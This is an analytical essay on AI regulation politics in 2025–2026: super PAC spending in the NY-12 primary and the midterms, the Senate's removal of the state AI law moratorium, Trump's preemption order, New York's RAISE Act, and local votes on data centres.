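The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* gave the lowest figures, probably because some spending had yet to appear in the filings. The gap between $15 million and $19 million is roughly what safety-minded groups outside Public First spent. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) did not divide the total by side, but if Leading the Future spent $8.1 million of it, Public First spent about $13 million, a little less than in Sataua's count. Sataua also reports that all outside groups spent more than $40 million. That would include $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg supporting another candidate, Micah Lasher, and spending by groups with no interest in AI.

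By any of these counts, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future, most likely by about two to one. Bores still finished second to Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote.

Lasher's win was hardly a victory for opponents of AI regulation, because he and the candidate Leading the Future had targeted and defeated both supported the RAISE Act. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* points out that Lasher had co-sponsored the act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. On election night he told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

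Even that may give it too much credit, since Lasher was the favourite and had Bloomberg's money. Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin wanted Bores to win, and many millions of dollars were also spent on advertising for Bores in that time, so the attacks don't explain the whole rise. But they plainly made him better known. The day before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Fairshake's method had worked because few voters cared about crypto, and that it was failing because Americans were beginning to care intensely about AI.

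Piper is right about the difference in attention, but the polls don't support "intensely", since AI was still near the bottom of most lists of voters' priorities. A simpler reason for the backlash is that Bores held the popular position and his opponents were rich people whom Manhattan Democrats already disliked. Public First's first advert for him began with "right-wing billionaires" trying to buy the seat.

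### What the adverts attacked

The adverts against Bores are some of the best evidence on whether professionals thought the AI safety movement's reputation would sway voters. Leading the Future had the money to test any message, and Vlasto told Politico that the group would run whatever campaign was "most effective".

The first advert against Bores, in December 2025, was about AI. It warned that the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, crush innovation and cost New York jobs. It also showed a New York Times report that "proponents of effective altruism" had attended a fundraiser Bores co-hosted, followed by a picture of Sam Bankman-Fried in prison, and asked whether these were the people who should be shaping AI safety "for our kids".

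The advert tying the RAISE Act to Bankman-Fried may have been aimed as much at Governor Kathy Hochul's office as at voters. The primary was still six months away, and Hochul was deciding at the time whether to sign the bill and had reportedly considered weakening it. The advert also reminded her of the guest list at her own fundraiser.

The second advert, in January, no longer mentioned AI regulation. It attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and claimed he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE". Immigration raids were leading the news, and federal agents had killed people in Minneapolis. Bores denied ever working on the ICE contract, said he had left Palantir because of it, and sent the group a cease-and-desist letter. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026)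 reports that Think Big had spent $326,000 on this advert, compared with nearly $120,000 on the first.

Bankman-Fried came up again in March, when voters received a leaflet with the claim that his "buddies" were "bankrolling Bores for Congress". CoinDesk's *Sam Bankman Fried’s past political cash gives AI PAC fuel* confirmed from state filings that a committee linked to Bankman-Fried had spent more than $100,000 helping Bores in an earlier campaign. Such support was unusual for a state candidate, though Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had also supported 196 members of Congress. According to CoinDesk, the leaflet's message was that Bores had taken a fraudster's money and would not admit it. The quoted text does not mention effective altruism or the risks of AI.

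By June the attack had become more general. A Think Big advert shown during a televised debate claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" Bores, according to Fortune (2026). In a statement to reporters, Vlasto used the same phrase but named the buyers as Anthropic, its investors and the effective altruist community.

Leading the Future thus gave journalists and voters different messages. Vlasto talked to journalists about Bores's "doomer" supporters and effective altruism, terms that political reporters would recognise. The messages to most voters were about ICE, the jailed fraudster Bankman-Fried and corporate money. This choice made sense given the awareness surveys, in which far more Americans recognised Bankman-Fried's name than could explain effective altruism. Manhattan's 12th is one of the most educated districts in the country, so an attack on effective altruism should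 have had a better chance there than almost anywhere else.

This evidence is limited because the first two adverts account for less than half a million dollars of the $8 million that Leading the Future spent, and no published figures break down the rest by subject. A campaign can also run a poor advert or save a good one for later. But the group would have had little reason to change the subject after one advert if its own research had shown that voters were put off by AI safety or effective altruism.

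### What happened in November

The AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 campaign, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). The total includes the two networks and several smaller groups. They spent $50.2 million to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans, a split due in large part to the New York primary.

Most of the money was spent before the autumn. Sledge found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, more than two-fifths of it for or against Bores, and that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end.

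That bet was on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews by 51.1% to 46.7%. Sataua counts about $4.8 million in support for Graham from American Mission and a group that supports data centres. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the AI money behind her at nearly $4.1 million. Andrews used this support against Graham in her campaign.

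The results in other contested races look bad for both networks, at least where they had backed Republicans.

| Race | AI super PAC money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Alabama 2nd | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |
| Florida 25th | $857,000 from Public First for Scott Singer (R); $260,000 from Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Moskowitz won |
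| Montana 1st | $590,000 from Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance, a group of workers and activists | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | About $270,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

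The Democrats won six of these seven races, whether the money against them came from the network that wants light regulation or the one that wants more. Singer and Marques lost with the support of Public First. Voters angry about AI companies' influence in general might have wanted to punish both networks, but the national result is a more ordinary explanation than a backlash against candidates who took AI money.

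Friedman (2026) reports in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* that Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993. Republicans lost nearly everywhere they could, including Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000 to help the Republican senator. It is therefore hard to argue that millions of dollars of AI money sank Graham in South Carolina, another conservative state.

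Safe seats distort the record in the other direction. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries and one had lost. Public First had won every race it entered except the one in Manhattan. A group can easily build such a record by giving modest sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. AI or crypto super PACs spent money in 171 contests, and White counts 105 of them as safe bets. Donations in safe races may earn gratitude from a future committee chair, but the candidates' victories don't show that the money won any votes.

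Measuring the effect of AI money would require comparing the candidates it supported with similar candidates in similar seats. If Republicans backed by Leading the Future lost by more than the others, the connection might have hurt them. Nobody appears to have published that comparison yet, and there may be too few contested races for it to be conclusive. The results show that AI money could not reliably save the candidates it supported in a bad year for their party, but not whether it shifted the vote by a point or two in either direction.

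### How much the money explains

Neither network existed before August 2025, so their election spending can't explain why public support for AI rules had achieved so little by then. Congress had passed no general AI safety law, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. Possible reasons include lobbying, donors' preferences, and the ordinary obstacles that Gilens and Page found, which stop most popular proposals even without super PAC spending.

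Whatever the money did to voters, it could still have mattered afterwards by frightening legislators. Billen thinks Fairshake's record in 2024 frightened many Democrats. Officials who are unsure what their constituents think have reason to be cautious, and the research on misperception suggests that many officials are sure but wrong. Seeing a colleague lose after a $40 million campaign is easier to remember than a poll. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, thinks much of Fairshake's leverage depended on this fear.

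Fear of this kind lasts only if those who inspire it keep winning. In September 2026 Democratic senators blocked a major bill that the crypto industry wanted, and in November Brown won back a Senate seat despite more than $60 million of crypto money against him (Lang and Price, 2026, *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*). Leading the Future's most prominent success was the defeat of Bores, but the seat in Congress went to another sponsor of the RAISE Act. By October even Sam Altman thought AI money in politics was clearly not working.

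The best evidence of successful deterrence would be bills that legislators decided not to introduce, but these leave no record. A few candidates were not deterred. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He criticised AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won his primary. State legislators may be harder to scare than members of Congress because their races cost their allies less to defend.

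By late June 2026, groups in favour of AI safety had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, according to figures from Transformer that Rogelberg cites. But the industry's side had much more money left. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* found that Leading the Future's main committee ended June with $31.5 million, while the three super PACs tied to Public First had about $2 million between them.

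But little of the money for regulation came from the public that wanted it. Apart from Anthropic's $20 million, Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's main super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together contributed more than $2 million. Bores raised about $420,000 in the last three months of 2025 from donors with ties to AI safety groups, and another $364,000 from employees of the major AI companies.

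Anthropic barred Public First from spending its $20 million gift on elections, but a gift that pays for an organisation's other work still frees money for campaigns. Between April and June 2026, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to the super PAC supporting Bores. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, so voters in Manhattan could not find out whose money it was.

This arrangement gave the movement more electoral power than it had ever had, but made it harder to rebut the charge that the movement served a company's interests. It also left the campaign for regulation vulnerable if Anthropic changed its position. Anthropic had lobbied to soften SB 1047 and might one day prefer a moderate federal law to stricter state laws.

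## Where public pressure changed the outcome

In the summer of 2025, before either super PAC network existed, the AI industry nearly won its biggest legislative victory. The House had passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Senate Republican leaders supported it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

That defeat suggests that public support gave advocates of AI rules at least some leverage. But senators had also heard from governors, state attorneys general, child-safety groups and a popular podcaster, any of whom could have changed the result. Later decisions on AI are useful comparisons because a majority of the public wanted more regulation throughout but got its way only some of the time.

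### The Senate vote on state AI laws

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed the temporary ban on state AI laws in 2024. It would spare companies from having to follow 50 different sets of rules while Congress wrote one national set. The essay *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* objected that Congress did not need to block all state laws in advance, because it could override a harmful one whenever it appeared.

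Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* recounts how Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea of a moratorium at a hearing in May 2025. House Republicans then put it in President Trump's 940-page budget bill, which the House passed on 22 May. Toscano and Bailey wrote that Americans were unaware of the provision at the time. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia who voted for the bill, posted in June that she would have voted no if she had known the provision was there.

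A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need, but every provision has to concern taxes or spending. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. States that regulated AI would lose access to a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure and broadband. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes how this backfired. Opponents warned that the wording put the whole $42 billion federal broadband programme at risk, which gave even states with little interest in AI a reason to object.

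By late June the opposition included much of the Republican Party outside Washington. StateScoop reported letters from 40 state attorneys general (Nguyen counts 37) and more than 260 state legislators from all 50 states. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote that they backed Trump's bill but could not support its AI moratorium. Many of these officials had state laws to defend. According to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), 43 states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016.

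Child-safety groups made the most personal arguments. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the ban would let companies market dangerous products with impunity. Common Sense Media lobbied senators with its own poll and the appeals it advertised in *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*.

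The outcome of the bargaining depended on Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The ban threatened her state's ELVIS Act, which stops AI tools from copying a musician's voice without consent. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted laws protecting children and artists.

The exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects the objections. More than 130 child-safety and consumer groups argued that a law written to control AI burdens it by design, so the exemption would protect very little. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said that even the ELVIS Act might not qualify.

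On the morning of Monday 30 June, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to the White House, took over the first hour of Steve Bannon's podcast to attack what he called "AI amnesty". Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people then contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon phoned Blackburn and promised her his audience's support. At about 8 pm she announced that the compromise was "not acceptable", and an hour later she filed an amendment with Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, to remove the ban altogether. Blackburn's office disputes that Bannon persuaded her.

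Trump could probably have saved the ban by endorsing it. In the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State* (2025), Davis says he texted Trump to ask him to stay neutral despite pressure from Cruz, David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Cruz said Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) noted that Trump never said anything specific about the ban in public. Senators voted shortly after 4 am.

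The contest was much closer than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Democrats had 47 votes, counting the independents who sit with them, so they needed four Republicans to reach 51. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul already opposed the ban, Blackburn became the third, and Susan Collins of Maine became the fourth when she signed on to the amendment late Monday evening. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* also counts Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the rebels. Nearly all the other Republicans, including Cruz, seem to have switched because the ban was already lost. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep it.

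### How much of the result was public opinion

The Senate's vote matched public opinion. In Toscano and Bailey's June poll, 55% of voters opposed the ban and 18% supported it. *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (Gross, 2025) quotes the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who thought the vote reflected how unpopular unregulated AI was with voters. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues agree that the decision matched majority opinion, but leave open what motivated the senators.

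However, between 22 May, when the House passed the ban, and 1 July, people with access to senators found out about it and organised. This explains the timing better than public opinion, which can hardly have turned against the ban in those weeks.

The figure of 9,000 contacts is Davis's own count, and it comes to only about 170 per office if all of them went to the 53 Republican senators. The contacts may have mattered because Bannon's listeners are the kind of committed Trump supporters who vote in Republican primaries. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group with some reason to claim the credit for itself, told Nguyen that events went basically as Davis and Bannon described. Thierer, who was on the losing side, thought Republicans' hostility to Big Tech had made the difference.

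So organised allies seem to have defeated the ban, with help from public opinion. Most voters opposed the ban, but their opposition alone had not stopped it in the House. It did let senators side with the governors and Bannon without fear of offending voters, and the governors might not have written their letter if most voters had wanted the ban.

The AI safety movement played a supporting role, and its reputation does not seem to have been a problem. Encode, Common Sense Media, an association of school superintendents and others signed a letter warning about scams and deepfakes, and Blackburn put it on her Senate website. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* mentions that Dario Amodei wrote against the ban in the New York Times and that Anthropic's lobbying had reportedly annoyed the White House.

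Cruz blamed the defeat on China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", among others. The account in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) does not mention effective altruists.

### The executive order of December 2025

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were looking for another way to pass the ban that November and were considering adding it to the annual defence bill. Congress again left it out. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order with much the same aim.

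A president can't repeal a state law. But he can direct federal lawyers to challenge it in court, attach conditions to some federal grants, and ask regulators to claim that their existing rules override it. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has the text of the order, which did all of this:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws.
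- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose broadband money that was not for building networks, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider putting similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
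- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceiving consumers overrides state laws that make AI models change "truthful outputs".
- White House advisers had to draft a preemption law for Congress.

The order required the draft law to exempt state rules on child safety and most state rules on data centres. These subjects were among those that had caused the most public anger, so the White House may have been trying to avoid a repeat of July. But the exemptions applied only to the draft law, not to the lawsuits.

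Public opinion had little chance to stop the order because no legislator had to vote for it and Trump could not run for another term. Opponents could only resist each step afterwards. Four days after the order, Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

### What has happened to the order since

The administration has been slow to act on the order. In June 2026, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported no indication that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) refers to a Justice Department suit over Colorado's AI Act, alongside one by Elon Musk's company xAI. The discrepancy may depend on whether joining a company's case counts as suing.

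No court ruled on Colorado's act before the state replaced it. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a milder law based on notifying people, which EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure may have contributed, but Colorado had already postponed the original act in 2025, months before the order, after complaints from businesses and Polis himself.

The FTC's statement was due in March. On 1 July the commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft, which suggested that federal rules might override a law like Colorado's. By then Colorado had repealed its law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The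 White House had said it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children.

States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them. Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a bill sponsored by Mary Edly-Allen, who described the state to the Associated Press as "pretty independent." The bill would require developers of the largest models to plan against catastrophes and have an independent auditor check whether they follow their own plans.

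Only Congress can settle how far federal law overrides these rules, and it has moved towards the states' position. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Leading members of both parties criticised the draft. In July the pair introduced part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as requiring audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models. It would also bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

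In November Trahan proposed what she called "floor preemption". States could keep rules that protect people more than the federal law does, but the federal law would override weaker ones. This is close to what most voters in Demand Progress's poll wanted, though there is no evidence that Trahan was responding to polls. Democrats had just won the House, which gave her party more say over the wording.

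The House may still not vote on it soon. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached*).

### The RAISE Act in New York

New York's governor negotiated over the details of the RAISE Act, a popular proposal that the legislature passed in June 2025, while Congress was still considering the moratorium. The bill would have barred companies from releasing an advanced model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster, such as killing or seriously injuring 100 people. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Transformer reported that the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, had urged lawmakers to withdraw the bill.

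Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order, on the legislature's promise to amend it afterwards. The amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. They removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must still publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

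Public opinion may have helped the act become law. Hochul faced re-election in 2026, and her opponents could easily have attacked her for vetoing a safety law. She also signed it despite the president's threats against states. But there is no direct evidence that she was thinking of voters, and industry lobbying and her own views could explain both the signature and the changes.

Majority support for regulation helped least in the bargaining over the bill's text. New Yorkers who wanted AI regulated would have heard that the governor had signed an AI safety law, but few would have asked about the size of the fines, which the companies that might have to pay them had every reason to follow closely. Similarly, California had enacted the milder SB 53 after its governor vetoed SB 1047.

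### Forty-one local votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters decided 41 local contests over data centres, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown.

| What was on the ballot | Contests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Approved |
| Partial bans, such as on large facilities only | 12 | Approved |
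| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, financial guarantees, or a public vote on large projects | 5 | Approved |
| Advisory statements against data centres | 2 | Approved |
| Advisory statements for data centres | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning or other steps to allow particular projects | 6 | Rejected |
| Extra reviews for industrial projects in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Rejected |

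Nine of the contests were advisory, so opponents of development won 31 binding votes. Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) names five Ohio towns that approved outright bans. Bonatesta counts three, probably because she classes bans with narrow exceptions as partial.

The phrasing of the questions can't explain the results. Opponents of data centres won 27 of the 28 contests in which they needed a "yes" and all 13 in which they needed a "no". A bias towards voting "yes" would have helped the pro-development measures just as much.

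The towns were not typical, though. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which usually arise where a project already has opponents. Across all the contests, 77% of voters rejected development, compared with the 65% of Americans who opposed a local data centre in the University of Massachusetts survey. One would expect a higher figure if the ballots were concentrated in places with a dispute.

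### Why these voters got their way

Americans want more regulation of data centres about as much as they want more regulation of AI. In a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October 2026, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI and 78% said the same about data centres (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). Among Republicans, the figures were 68% and 69%. But the public could turn its view directly into a decision only on data centres.

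In a referendum, unlike an ordinary election, a voter's view on the issue counts in full, even if the voter cares far more about inflation. The result depends on how many people hold each view and vote.

A direct vote also separates the issue from party loyalty. According to Mills, Nathaniel Persily said in Newsweek's webinar that there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that restricted data centres. A Republican who disliked a nearby project could vote against it and for a Republican congressman on the same ballot.

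The data centre and the power bill gave people a reason to demand a vote. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he asked people on their doorsteps about their problems. A resident can see where the site will be, knows which council has to approve it and can ask neighbours for signatures. Local governments also control land use, so a town's vote can stop a data centre, but it can't control how OpenAI tests a model.

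Andrew Mamo noted that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. Abbott lost despite the shift. Mamo took both governors' shifts as a sign of public pressure, but acknowledged that he had not seen their private polling.

None of these measures was about AI models, so they don't amount to a mandate for rules on models. If enough places refused data centres, AI development might slow, but only as a side effect of decisions about land, water and electricity.

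Many voters' objections would apply to any data centre, even one unrelated to AI. People in Brent Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and complained that nobody worked there. When he explained that data centres run services such as Netflix and GPS, some answered that those services already worked fine. Mamo warned against treating local opposition as a national mandate even on data centres, since some parts of the country want the investment.

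### The federal actions of June 2026

The federal government has also restricted AI models directly. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could offer them again from 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

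The AI safety movement had long wanted the government to be able to hold back a dangerous model, but no legislature had agreed. Security concerns explain the withdrawal better than public pressure does, even though most Americans wanted more regulation and the midterms were five months away. The government used export controls, a national security power, without a vote or any public campaign for the withdrawal.

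The timing also makes public opinion a less likely explanation. Trump abandoned an order on advanced models in May, reportedly at the urging of Musk and others, then signed one a few weeks later. Public opinion is unlikely to have shifted much in that time. The administration also did not act as if it wanted credit from voters. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

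That secrecy makes the administration's motives hard to establish. Its quarrel with Anthropic might have made it more willing to act against that company, although the request to OpenAI suggests that the quarrel was not the only reason. Knowing that most voters favoured tighter rules could have made the decision easier, but there is no evidence that public opinion prompted it.

### What the successful cases had in common

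| Decision | Visible to the public | Direct vote | Organised allies | Party split | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate vote on the moratorium, July 2025 | Hardly at first, much more by late June | No | Governors, attorneys general, child-safety groups, Bannon's audience | Democrats united against the ban, Republicans divided | Senate removed the ban |
| Executive order against state laws, December 2025 | Moderately | No | Many of the same groups, but no vote to influence | Critics in both parties | In force, but most state laws remain |
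| RAISE Act, 2025 | Little, especially the details | No | Safety groups for it, industry groups against | Supporters in both parties | Passed, then weakened |
| Local data centre measures, November 2026 | Highly | Yes | Residents and local campaigners | Little difference | Opponents of development won 40 of 41 |
| Federal action on AI models, June 2026 | Little beforehand | No | No public campaign evident | No vote to show one | Two models withdrawn for under three weeks |

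The public's side won clearly in the moratorium fight and the local votes. In both cases, people could picture the harm, whether a chatbot encouraging a child's suicide or a higher electricity bill. Both ended in a yes-or-no vote on a fixed date, and each time the winning side had organised supporters and backing across party lines.

Both were also mostly efforts to stop something. Opponents of the moratorium only had to get one provision removed from a bill, and opponents of a data centre only had to block its construction. Passing a new rule for AI models is harder, because supporters have to win in each chamber, satisfy the governor or president and then defend the details. The sponsors of the RAISE Act got it passed but lost many of the details.

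Five decisions are far too few to show which of these conditions matter. The two successes share most of them, so nobody can tell whether a direct vote would have worked without the power bill, or whether Blackburn would have changed her mind without the governors. The cases are not independent, since Trump turned to an executive order partly because Congress had refused the ban. The list also includes only decisions that made the news.

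The Illinois bill doesn't fit the pattern. It concerned catastrophic risks from AI models, with no nearby building to object to and no referendum. It still passed almost unanimously, with an audit requirement that California and New York lacked. Legislators sometimes adopt such rules without much visible pressure from voters. The FRONTIER Act will be a harder test because it would also create new duties for developers, and the industry has more at stake in a national law than in any one state's.
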